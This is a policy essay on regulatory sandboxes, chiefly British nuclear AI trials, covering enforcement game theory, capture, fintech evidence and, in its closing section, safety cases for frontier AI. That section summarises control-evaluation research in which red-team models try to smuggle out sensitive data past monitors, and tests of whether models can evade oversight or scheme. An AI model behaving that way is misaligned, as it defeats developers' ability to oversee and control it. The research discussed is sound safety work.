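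| EU AI Act sandboxes | Fines for developers who follow the plan and guidance in good faith; some limits on reusing personal data | Liability to third parties; the authority's power to suspend tests |
| US SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal regulations named in a waiver | State law; the company's duty to explain and control risks |
| Utah | State requirements or penalties named in an agreement | Federal law; the conditions of the agreement |
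| Texas | Some state licences and requirements, for up to 36 months | Federal law; core prohibitions in the state's AI law |
| US reactor pilot programme | The need for an NRC licence during the test | The need for a safety analysis and the Energy Department's authorisation |

A British nuclear licensee that wanted to use AI to read weld X-rays would gain little from most of this relief, because its main problem is a lack of test data. It would also remain liable for nuclear damage under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which does not require victims to prove fault. Disapplying a prescriptive rule that is peripheral to the site's work, such as a restriction on flying an inspection drone, could help more, provided the licensee could still show that the flight was safe.

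## Collaboration and enforcement: independence, capture and fairness

Even when a sandbox does not relax any rules, it changes how a regulator and a company deal with each other. In a workshop, inspectors ask engineers to describe the weak points of their design. The same regulator may later have to refuse that design, or prosecute the company for misusing it. Companies will admit weaknesses only if they do not expect to be punished for it, but a regulator that never punishes anyone cannot deter companies from hiding problems.

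### The enforcement dilemma

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes this problem as a game between a factory and a pollution agency. The factory can pursue the purpose of the law or evade it, and the agency can be flexible or enforce every rule strictly. Scholz loosely based two of the outcomes on real cases in California and made up the other two. Each cell gives the factory's yearly cost and the pollution removed.

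| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory complies** | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| **Factory evades** | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

The factory saves $1 million by evading, whether the agency is flexible or strict. Under a strict agency, a factory that complies pays for its own improvements and also for the equipment in the rulebook. The agency removes more pollution by being strict, whatever the factory does. If they meet only once, they will probably end up in the bottom right-hand cell, where the factory evades and the agency is strict, although both would prefer the top left, where the factory complies and the agency is flexible.

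In a sandbox, a company would comply by revealing a weakness and correcting it, and would evade by hiding it. A strict regulator would use whatever the company revealed against it.

The outlook improves if the agency and the factory deal with each other repeatedly. The agency can then play "tit for tat", starting out flexible, becoming strict after an evasion, and becoming flexible again once the factory complies. Suppose the factory values a cost next year at 80% of the same cost today. In millions of dollars, complying every year costs 2 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8² and so on, which adds up to $10 million. Always evading costs $1 million in the first year and $3 million in every later year, or $13 million in total with the same discounting. If the agency never became strict, always evading would cost only $5 million.

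Cooperation therefore depends on how much weight a company gives to future costs. With the costs in this example, complying is worthwhile only if the factory values next year's costs at more than 50% of today's, after allowing for the chance that it won't deal with the agency again. If it would value them at 80% when certain to face the agency again, the chance of doing so must be above 62.5%, because the two percentages are multiplied. A nuclear site licensee expects to deal with ONR for decades, but a software supplier that hopes to sell only one product may not.

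Scholz also assumed that each side learns after every round what the other did. If the agency took four years to discover the evasion, evading would cost about $9.1 million, less than complying. This is a serious problem for AI inspection software, whose mistakes can stay hidden for years.

Most firms may need only an occasional reminder that the threat of punishment is real. Scholz quotes an estimate from Chester Bowles, who had worked on price controls in wartime America. Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would always disobey. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if they believed the government would punish the 5%.

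### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, accepted much of this argument but thought regulators needed more than two responses, so they proposed an enforcement pyramid. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion and, if the company does not respond, moves up to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally its permanent loss. Persuasion resolves most cases, because companies know the regulator can escalate to these penalties.

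The middle layers make the threat believable. Braithwaite points out in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that a regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air cannot use it for an ordinary offence. Similarly, nobody would expect ONR to close a power station over a late software test, but it can write to the licensee, serve a legal notice requiring an improvement, or stop a single activity.

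Braithwaite suggested that regulators with the most drastic powers may need them least. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, he and colleagues had found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. He acknowledged that the data could not show whether this group got better results than the others.

For the pyramid to work in a sandbox, the regulator has to keep all its powers while the sandbox runs, because persuasion depends on the regulator being able to use them. A company that reports a weakness and corrects it should stay at the bottom of the pyramid, while one that conceals the same weakness should expect a tougher response. When there is immediate danger, the regulator has to stop the work first and discuss it afterwards, because there is no time to try persuasion and find that it fails.

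People within a company also want different things. Ayres and Braithwaite describe safety managers at coal mines who took an inspector aside to point out a fault that head office had refused to pay to fix. Friendly inspectors heard about such faults more often than those who arrived looking for offences. An engineer in an AI workshop might similarly welcome an inspector who insists on another month of testing, but the inspector would need the authority to require it.

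In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) argues that later writers largely reduced the theory to the pyramid and neglected the political questions around it. One of the main questions in the original book was how to keep cooperation from turning into capture.

### How cooperation becomes capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. Ayres and Braithwaite explain that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. The Australian regulators were less inclined to prosecute if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same firms, and recruited from the industry. People who expect to meet again have reason to be honest with each other, but also to avoid awkward decisions.

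British nuclear regulation is a small world of this kind. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), commissioned by the Prime Minister, counted 36 licensed or authorised nuclear sites in the country, including defence and medical sites.

Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as the weight a regulator gives the company's interests alongside the public's. Suppose the company and the regulator each score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they fight. If one exploits the other, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. When the company cheats, an independent regulator scores 1 by punishing it and 0 by letting it off, so it punishes the company.

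If the regulator gives the company's score a weight of 30%, letting a cheat off is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, compared with 1 for a fight. The regulator therefore no longer has a reason to punish cheats. But it still has a reason to make excessive demands of an honest company, because doing so is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5, compared with 3 for cooperating.

With other scores, the order can be reversed, so that a little sympathy may stop a regulator from making pointless demands before it affects the regulator's willingness to punish. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture". They think training can encourage it by teaching inspectors that it is wrong to harass a cooperative company and also wrong to ignore a dishonest one.

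Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of sympathy a sandbox produces. After the second British project, ONR reported that the regulators involved had gained confidence in the companies' approach to AI. They may well have had good reason, but their confidence rested mainly on what the companies had told them, because the workshops did not test whether the systems worked.

Ayres and Braithwaite's main remedy for capture is to involve a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group. It would see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and be able to bring its own enforcement action. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation*, on his website, that regulation without a third party "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

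The partners ONR acknowledged in its second project were regulators, nuclear companies, a technical services firm and a university. A union representative might have pressed harder on what would happen to radiographers' skills. However, an outside group would need security clearance to see some of the information nuclear sites hold, and the third party can itself be captured. The review *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence. Ayres and Braithwaite's own answer to capture is to let rival groups compete to be the third party, which would be difficult to arrange for a seven-month project.

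### Advice that sounds like approval

Nuclear companies already make decisions based on guesses about what the regulator thinks. One told Fingleton that it had rejected a modular manufacturing method that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said nobody had asked. A company may just as easily mistake an inspector's friendly question for approval.

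ONR's disclaimer on its sandbox findings protects it well legally, because English courts generally hold a public body to a promise only if the promise was clear and unqualified. The disclaimer is less effective at preventing wishful thinking by developers. A project manager who reads that ONR found "no fundamental reasons" against a design may order the equipment despite the disclaimer, which would make a refusal at the formal assessment much more expensive.

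A written record of each session would help more than a general disclaimer. It could show whether each point was an explanation of the law, the inspector's personal opinion or a question the company still had to answer. The company could then show its board the limits of what the regulator had agreed to.

Inspectors can also become attached to a design. If an inspector suggests rechecking one in 20 of the images that an AI system has cleared, and the company adopts the idea, that inspector will find it harder to conclude that one in 20 is too few when the safety case arrives. ONR has therefore promised that an independent team will make any later decision.

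The sandbox team and the assessors are not fully separate, because ONR also wants the whole organisation to learn from its sandboxes. It planned to share lessons from the second project with inspectors through its innovation cafés and an internal bulletin. The assessors need that knowledge, but it could also lead them to overlook the same problems as the sandbox team. To reduce this risk, they could read the sandbox's conclusions only after writing down what evidence they expect to see.

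Outsiders may misunderstand a sandbox too. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its system "took part in an ONR sandbox", and a buyer abroad might take this as a mark of safety. A disclaimer on the regulator's website will not reach everyone who sees the advertisement. It would be more effective to require companies, as a condition of taking part, either to keep the regulator's name out of their marketing or to state whenever they use it that the regulator has not approved the system.

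### Insiders and outsiders

Sandbox participants spend hours talking with the people who write the regulator's guidance, an advantage their competitors lack. In the British projects, taxpayers also paid part of the cost. An open call for participants makes this fairer, but it can still favour some companies. The three-week consultation before ONR's second project suited companies that already had an AI proposal and staff to spare, and the short timetable made it hard to include suppliers.

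Publishing the findings narrows the gap between participants and other companies. ONR published its report in April 2026, within weeks of the end of the project, so other companies did not have to wait long for the conclusions. ONR also planned a public event and a briefing for the industry's heads of innovation. But companies outside the project could not hear which questions the inspectors kept returning to, or which arguments failed to persuade them. ONR could share much of this by publishing the questions from each workshop, without saying which company answered them.

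Commercial secrecy limits what a regulator can publish. ONR promises to share the results of its sandboxes "where possible", and companies would probably stop bringing real problems if it revealed their trade secrets. But a summary that protects everyone can be too vague to use, such as "Developers should ensure that performance is adequate". ONR was more helpful when it disclosed that the waste-sorting system found only about 80% of its targets, because other developers can learn something from that figure about the state of the technology.

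Anonymity is difficult in such a small industry. Only two companies supplied the case on weld inspection, so specialists could often guess which of them had a particular problem. The participants should therefore agree at the start what kinds of result the regulator will publish, including unfavourable ones, because by the end the company with the worst results will have the strongest reason to object.

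### When somebody admits a breach

Suppose an engineer mentions during a workshop that staff have been using a trial version of the weld-reading software to decide which joints to repair. The company had told ONR that the software was still in development. The inspector at the workshop cannot ignore this. But if the remark leads straight to prosecution, other engineers will say less at the next workshop.

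Most weaknesses that companies reveal in an advisory sandbox break no law, because the design is hypothetical. The difficult cases involve what is already happening on a real site, and participants need written terms for these cases before the sandbox starts.

A promise never to punish anything disclosed in a sandbox would be a poor solution, because a company could join, confess to every breach it already knew about, and escape punishment. The promise would also weaken existing duties, since nuclear licensees must already have arrangements for reporting incidents on their sites. Some laws that create live-trial sandboxes offer relief from penalties, but normally for conduct that the regulator has agreed to in advance.

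More limited terms could treat prompt disclosure and correction as reasons for leniency. Governments had been offering similar incentives to companies that report and correct their own environmental violations, according to Potoski and Prakash (2004), in *The Regulation Dilemma*. For a nuclear sandbox, the terms might cover four points:

- The inspector will pass any sign of immediate danger to the site's regulatory team the same day.
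- The company must still report incidents through the normal channels.
- The regulator will count prompt disclosure in the company's favour, but not if the company had already concealed the breach.
- Nobody will use a weakness in a hypothetical design as evidence of an offence.

These terms leave room for judgement, so a cautious company lawyer may still tell the engineers to say nothing. The regulator can win trust only by applying the terms consistently over several projects. It also has to take action against participants when the terms call for it, or companies outside the sandbox will conclude that participants are protected from enforcement.

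### Are separate teams enough?

A separate assessment team works well if the regulator has enough specialists to staff it. Fingleton found a shortage of experienced nuclear staff among both regulators and companies. People who understand both nuclear safety and machine learning are presumably even rarer. If ONR had only four such inspectors and three had spent months in a sandbox, the fourth would have to assess every application that followed alone.

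Regulators usually try to prevent capture by rotating inspectors between companies, but this requires several people who can do the same job. In Scholz's game, rotation also gives both sides less reason to cooperate, because they do so partly in the expectation of meeting again. A regulator could address this by keeping good records, so that new inspectors can take a company's past conduct into account.

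Hiring outside experts does not entirely solve the problem. Adelard advised ONR on AI regulation in 2021, was paid by the industry to write the first pilot's mock case, and produced two more research reports for ONR in 2026. Nothing suggests that this affected its advice, which is often discouraging to companies that want to use AI. But the example shows that the same few people often meet in different roles.

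Planned reforms could enlarge the pool of experts but make regulators less separate from industry and from each other. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised better pay for specialist regulators and more secondments between industry, government and regulators. Better pay should help ONR keep its experts. Secondments spread knowledge, but an inspector who hopes to return to a company has a reason not to upset it. The government also plans to merge the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator into ONR. Both regulators took part in the second sandbox, and the merger will leave one fewer independent organisation to give a second opinion.

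ONR could compensate by borrowing assessors from regulators abroad, several of which have experience from the international RegLab exercises. A foreign specialist could review the technical argument even without knowing British law. ONR could also bar inspectors from assessing any proposal they had helped to shape, and publish how often it had to make an exception.

### Two warnings: the 737 MAX and Fukushima

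Official inquiries into two disasters show what can happen when a regulator and a company become too close. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In its final report on the crashes in September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives blamed both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

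The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

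In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. Since 2006, the regulators and TEPCO had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The regulators also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but they did not order it to act. The main nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An advisory safety commission had earlier told operators that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, and had then asked them to write the justification.

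A nuclear sandbox differs from the Boeing and Fukushima cases. The companies' staff make no findings on the regulator's behalf, and the workshops do not authorise anyone to operate anything. The project ends after a few months, and the regulator publishes a report. At Boeing, by contrast, company employees helped decide whether a real aircraft met the rules, and at Fukushima, the regulators failed for years to act on a known danger at a working plant.

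Some features of a sandbox could still develop in those directions. Companies should contribute to the good-practice guidance that the first RegLab group called for, because they know the equipment. But if they write most of the guidance and inspectors then judge those same companies against it, the arrangement will resemble the Japanese case, in which operators wrote their own justification. The regulator would need to keep control of the final text and explain publicly where it disagreed with the industry.

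The Boeing case also shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. Trust does not help if the employee who knows about a bad test result is afraid to mention it. A regulator that plans to rely on a test should therefore ask for all the results, including those from abandoned versions, and be able to speak to the people who ran the test.

### The cost of caution

Regulation can fail through excessive caution as well as through capture, and Fingleton argues that British nuclear regulation is too cautious. The review describes Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and lists this caution among the causes. A regulator gets blamed for an accident but gets no credit when a power station opens on time, so it has little reason to accept even a small risk. Delay also does harm, because the country keeps burning fossil fuels while it waits.

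The review adds that companies rarely challenge a regulator's decision because they fear delay or damage to their reputation. Many also have little competition, and so little reason to control costs. Companies therefore adopt expensive precautions well beyond what ALARP requires, and these gradually become the new standard. This corresponds to the top right-hand cell of Scholz's game, where a company that has done what it should still faces the highest costs.

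This is a good argument for sandboxes. In one, the company that rejected modular manufacturing could have quickly learned the regulator's actual opinion. ONR says the review cites the AI sandbox as a success. The evidence for the review's wider diagnosis is harder to check, because Fingleton did not reference individual consultation responses in the main text, partly so that people would speak openly. Companies that pay for safety measures also have an interest in calling them excessive.

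The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026 and aimed to carry them out by the end of 2027, but insisted that this was "not deregulation". The changes it promised included defining "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and giving ONR a statutory objective to further the government's goals for growth, climate and national security. It also criticised ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose to the public from a nuclear site, given that the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The comparison shows that the target is very low, but the ALARP test also depends on the cost of avoiding the extra dose, which may be very little in some cases.

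Lawyers and conservationists objected to different parts of the programme. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), a commentary from the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, accepts that the current system is too complex but warns that treating caution as inefficiency could shift the standard by which regulators judge risk. It also points out that several regulators with different duties check one another, and that merging their decisions could remove this protection. CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, complains in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the taskforce included no environmental scientists. Hampshire & Isle of Wight Wildlife Trust's *From false choices to real risk* describes the environmental reforms as a gradual weakening of safeguards. The last two criticisms mainly concern planning and wildlife law, so they have less bearing on how ONR assesses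 a reactor or an AI system.

The new objective for ONR matters more for sandboxes. Unlike the arrangement in Japan, it does not put the regulator inside a ministry that promotes nuclear power, and climate and security are public interests. But on any particular project, the decision that is better for climate and security will usually also be more profitable for the company. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, this is similar to giving the company's score more weight, which could make ONR more reasonable towards good proposals or more reluctant to reject bad ones.

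ONR (2025) told the taskforce that its duty to provide independent assessment "remains central", and in evidence published by the UK Parliament it described independence in its decisions as "very much a red line". In instructions quoted in Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment*, the Prime Minister asks regulators to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping individual decisions independent.

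An inspector can easily do both when a company asks an early question about a design on paper. Doing both is much harder once the company has spent £100 million and the evidence turns out to be weak. A sandbox can reduce that pressure if inspectors raise serious objections early, while the company can still change its plans cheaply. If they hold back to keep the discussion friendly, the independent team will have to judge the design after the company has spent the money.

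## What is known about whether sandboxes work

People who call a sandbox successful may mean that companies raised more money, that they got approval sooner, that the regulator became more competent, or that the technology turned out to be safer. One can improve while another gets worse. For example, if inspectors ask fewer questions, approval will be quicker, but they may miss a dangerous fault. Researchers have rigorously measured only how much money companies raised, and their evidence comes from finance.

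| Outcome | Evidence from finance | Evidence from nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | Statistical studies with comparison groups | None, and of little relevance to large licensees |
| Time to approval | Firms' statements that approval was faster | Participants' opinion that the exercise will speed up deployment |
| Regulator competence | Case studies and regulators' own accounts | Feedback from the regulators who took part |
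| Safety or consumer protection | Case studies of harm to consumers | No operating results from the systems discussed |

### Funding after the FCA's sandbox

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied firms that entered the FCA's sandbox between 2016 and 2019. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants in that period, and the researchers had usable data on 56 of those accepted. Because the FCA admitted firms in five groups, the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with those that would enter later.

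After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. If quarters are independent, that would increase the chance of raising money at least once in two years from about 40% to 54%. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

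Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the 15% figure depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The change in the chance of raising money does not depend on the unit, and the researchers also found a positive effect using methods that treat the zeros differently.

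A further comparison, of 54 sandbox firms with 158 outside firms of similar age, industry and location, gave almost the same results as the earlier analysis. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, against 60% of the outside firms. The chance that a sandbox firm would obtain a patent in a given quarter rose from 0.8% before entry to 1.6% afterwards.

The funding effect was larger for young firms and for investors who were foreign or new to the firm. It was about half as large if the chief executive had a background in law or finance. This fits the idea that the FCA's supervision reassured investors who knew little about a firm, and that its advice saved the firm legal costs. But investors may also have treated acceptance as an endorsement. The TIE Institute's *New Publication in the Information Systems Journal* reports that Kindermann, Kraljev and Flatten also found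 that sandbox membership improved funding, but less so for firms that presented themselves as strongly entrepreneurial.

### Did the sandbox help, or did the FCA choose well?

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from that of selection. Firms in the sandbox should outperform similar outsiders even before they enter if the FCA picks better firms, and should improve after they enter if the sandbox helps them.

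One study matched 38 sandbox firms with 38 high-growth start-ups from the same industries and founding years. The sandbox firms raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% after it, compared with 12.8% for the other start-ups. A similar comparison of company accounts showed that sandbox firms had more employees than firms outside the sandbox, but no significant growth after entry. The differences therefore seemed to result more from which firms were selected than from anything that happened in the sandbox.

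The sample was too small to rule out a benefit. Based on the published statistics, the true change in the chance of raising money was probably between a fall of 8 percentage points and a rise of 6. That range includes the 3-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found, but not a 50% increase, which for these firms would be nearly 10 points. Differences in data and method may partly explain the disagreement, since the two teams used different data and Cornelli and colleagues allowed the effect of entering a sandbox to vary with a firm's age and location.

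Hellmann and colleagues also found signs of a wider benefit. Two to three quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after a year other firms in the industry raised money more often. The fundraising result is fairly weak because the researchers tested nine time lags and reported a significant rise at only one. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such rise about 20% of the time even if the sandbox had no effect.

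Selection bias is hard to remove because researchers can match firms on traits they can observe, such as age and industry, but not on how good a firm's product is or how determined its founders are. Suppose that 80% of firms with strong products survive and 40% of firms with weak ones do. If seven in eight sandbox firms have strong products, but only half of other firms do, then 75% of sandbox firms and 60% of other firms will survive. Those are the survival rates that Cornelli and colleagues found, even though the sandbox has no effect in this example.

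The firms that the FCA rejected from its sandbox would make a better comparison group, but the FCA does not publish their names. Some of them may be among the firms outside the sandbox in these studies.

Selection would also distort any simple comparison of approval times. Firms told the FCA that authorisation was simpler and faster with help from a case officer, but no published study appears to have measured the difference. The FCA accepted only 10% of sandbox applicants in 2025/26 and gave priority to firms that could apply for authorisation within three months, according to its *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures. Firms that well prepared would probably get approval sooner than others even without a sandbox.

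### Why funding says nothing about safety

Investors care whether a firm will make money. A sandbox can improve a firm's prospects by making approval more likely, without making its product safer for customers or neighbours. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged that they could not assess the effects on consumers or financial stability.

The FCA nevertheless uses funding as evidence of success. Its *10 Year Anniversary* report includes the 50% and 15% figures and states that eight in ten firms found the FCA's innovation services useful. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* includes a case study of Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial documents clearer and raised about £2.7 million after testing its product. The funding shows that investors liked the company, but it doesn't show whether customers understood the documents better.

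Evidence on consumer protection is less encouraging. *Regulatory Sandboxes*, by the law professor Hilary Allen (2025), discusses Douglas Sarro's study of Canadian cryptocurrency trading platforms. Sarro found that regulators kept using special sandbox arrangements long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. Regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional trading or had already caused serious harm to consumers. The study casts doubt on the assumption that regulators in a sandbox will spot new dangers early, though it does not show whether consumers would have done better under ordinary rules.

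Allen also argues that sandboxes give regulators a skewed picture of an industry, because only volunteers take part. Firms that already comply with the rules do not need a sandbox, and those that think the rules do not apply to them stay away. A nuclear licensee cannot claim that the rules do not apply to it, but the companies that volunteer are probably better prepared and more open than the rest. Inspectors who learn about AI from them may be less ready for a careless applicant.

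A 2019 report for the United Nations, which Allen quotes, concluded that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in financial sandboxes without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. These findings support the nuclear regulators' decision to use discussions instead of live trials. They also raise the possibility that ordinary advice would work almost as well as a sandbox.

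### What the nuclear organisers report

ONR concluded that its second project had reduced uncertainty about the weld and waste applications, but acknowledged that it based this on feedback from the project's partners. The companies are the best judges of their own doubts, but they had spent months on the project and want good relations with their regulator. ONR's report does not list what the companies were unsure about before and after the project, so outsiders cannot tell which doubts the discussions resolved.

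Participants can also benefit from becoming less certain. For example, a company that learns its test images contain no normal welds should become less confident in its system. A useful measure would count both the specific questions participants answered and the new ones they discovered.

The regulators who took part said they understood AI better afterwards, but ONR did not report any test of what they had learned. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Review of progress against recommendations in Post Implementation Review of Part 3* (2024) called the first pilot "successful". The department worked closely with ONR on this review. Because the review checked whether ONR had acted on earlier recommendations, launching the pilot counted as progress regardless of its results. MHRA and the CAA also assessed their own trials, but they published some measurements.

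Better evidence would be an application that passed a formal assessment after a sandbox and then worked well on site. ONR gave no such example in April 2026. It still described the weld and waste systems as "proposed concepts". It also recalled lessons from the first pilot, but did not report that anyone had deployed or formally assessed the inspection software or the glovebox AI. This does not mean the exercises failed, because the second project had only just ended and less than three years had passed since the first pilot's workshops.

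ONR plans a review in early 2027, in which the organiser, the companies and the project's funder, the Regulatory Innovation Office, will judge their own work. They could still produce useful evidence by publishing which designs the companies have submitted, changed or abandoned, and which advice from the sandbox led to each decision.

### When a failed application is a success

An abandoned design may be one of the best results a sandbox can produce. Suppose ten companies each plan to spend £5 million preparing an AI system for formal assessment, and seven of the systems have flaws that would lead to refusal. A sandbox that costs £300,000 per application finds the flaws in five of the seven, and those companies abandon their designs. Half the applications have failed, but the sandbox has saved the companies £25 million in preparation at a total cost of £3 million.

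The sandbox might also discourage a company whose system would have worked, and nobody would notice unless someone later followed up on the abandoned proposals.

A favourable result from a sandbox provides little information if almost every proposal gets one. Suppose half of all proposals are workable, and a day's discussion finds no fundamental obstacle in 95% of the workable ones and 80% of the others. A favourable result then raises the chance that a proposal is workable from 50% to only 54%. If the discussion cleared just 30% of the unworkable proposals, the chance would rise to 76%. ONR's finding of "no fundamental reasons" against the weld and waste systems is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often such a workshop would detect a bad design.

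Regulators learn little about the technology from some failures. In 2020, an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country where it wanted to operate. Allen reports that only nine of 38 applications passed the assessment, and two reached live testing. A firm that did not meet one country's entry criteria may still have had a good product. Organisers should therefore record why each application failed, as well as how many failed.

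### An evaluation that would tell

A convincing evaluation would have to begin before the sandbox opened. The regulator could invite more proposals than it had room for, remove the unsuitable ones and choose among the rest at random. Strong companies would then be no more likely than weak ones to be admitted. Companies that missed out could join a later round.

If a lottery is impractical, researchers could match each application in the sandbox with one outside it that has a similar hazard, AI role and stage of development. The regulator could also give the researchers confidential access to applications it narrowly rejected. Companies outside the sandbox should still receive the regulator's ordinary advice, so that the comparison shows what the sandbox adds.

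Researchers should measure the time from a company's first approach to the regulator until the decision. If formal assessment normally takes 18 months but takes 14 after a seven-month sandbox, the company waits three months longer overall, even though the assessment is four months shorter. The figures should also include applications that companies withdrew or the regulator refused. Otherwise, sandboxes could appear to speed up decisions only because difficult cases had dropped out.

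The researchers could also compare how many questions inspectors ask about each safety case before and after the regulator introduced sandboxes. A fall might mean that companies were writing better safety cases, or that regulatory capture had made inspectors less demanding. To find out which, independent assessors could review the same documents with the companies' names removed. If they found serious gaps that the inspectors had missed, that would suggest capture.

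Researchers could test regulators' competence more directly by writing two equally difficult mock safety cases, each with 20 deliberate flaws, and giving inspectors one before the sandbox and the other afterwards. Suppose participants find nine flaws the first time and 14 the second, while colleagues outside the sandbox improve from nine to ten. The participants' extra improvement of four flaws would be evidence that the sandbox had taught them something useful.

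Safety will take the longest to measure. If ten AI systems ran for five years without a serious incident, researchers could conclude from the 3/*n* rule only that the incident rate was below about 6% per system per year. They would also need to track earlier warnings, such as defects that the AI missed in routine checks, and compare them with how conventional methods do on the same job.

Small numbers are a problem for the other comparisons too. Suppose decision times typically vary by about eight months either side of the average, and a sandbox saves six months. Researchers would need nearly 30 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two British projects have covered only a handful, so regulators in several countries would have to pool their results. Because legal procedures differ, they would have to compare sandbox and ordinary applications within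 each country. The test with deliberate flaws needs far fewer companies, and ONR could try it at its next sandbox.

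## Sandboxes and safety cases for frontier AI

Most of the AI systems in the nuclear sandboxes did a single job. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, can write software, search records and carry out long tasks as agents. For these models, researchers have borrowed the safety case from nuclear power, aviation and similar industries. A company that uses a frontier model for one defined task can keep much of the nuclear method, but a developer deciding whether to release the model to everyone can keep much less, because the developer does not know how people will use it.

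### From proposals to worked examples

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defined a frontier safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to the paper, a developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. The fourth kind of argument is for AI much more powerful than today's, when people might defer to credible AI advisers on whether a system is safe.

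Inability and control arguments both have counterparts in the robotic glovebox. A robot arm too weak to break the wall supports an inability argument, and a wall strong enough to withstand the arm supports a control argument. The arm stays weak, but an inability argument about a model no longer applies once developers build a more capable one. Trustworthiness is harder to show because it depends on the AI component itself, and the glovebox group refused to assign that component a reliability figure.

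*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, recommended safety cases for both company self-regulation and government regulation. Developers could already write rudimentary ones, but safety cases for future systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs. Buhl and colleagues left open when and how a developer should update its case after release.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. It has no power to license a model, so its examples resemble the mock assurance cases of the nuclear sandboxes. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues from the institute and Redwood Research, considers a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company. The developer wants to show that the agent will not smuggle out sensitive data. A "red team" of testers builds models that try to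 do so in a copy of the working environment. The developer must then defend three claims: that the red team brought out the model's full ability, that the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published research that could support an inability argument. It tested whether models could evade oversight and understand their own situation well enough to scheme, which means secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. A model that does badly on these tests probably cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Developers would need a different argument for a later model that does well.

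*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique based on established safety engineering, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. It objects that frontier AI researchers rarely use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The first nuclear pilot's mock safety case included a separate claim about future performance for that purpose, which a frontier AI safety case lacks if it covers only the release decision.

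### What carries over

Writing a mock safety case before rules exist also works for frontier AI. Korbak and colleagues' three claims identify evidence that a developer would need under almost any law, and developing them did not require anyone to release a dangerous model.

Joint discussion should also carry over to frontier AI. Developers know how they trained and tested a model, but people who run hospitals or power stations know what happens when a procedure goes wrong. A developer might report that its monitor detects 99% of harmful actions within an hour, and a plant engineer would want to know what the agent could do in that hour. Outsiders have already reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case in writing. A workshop would also let them question the people who produced the evidence.

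As in the nuclear sandboxes, regulators can learn from real examples, provided that developers show them more than the finished documents.

A developer can release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to selected customers, then to the public. In one respect this is easier than in nuclear power, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use and switch it off quickly. The company loses that advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because people can then copy the model and the company cannot recall it.

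### What does not

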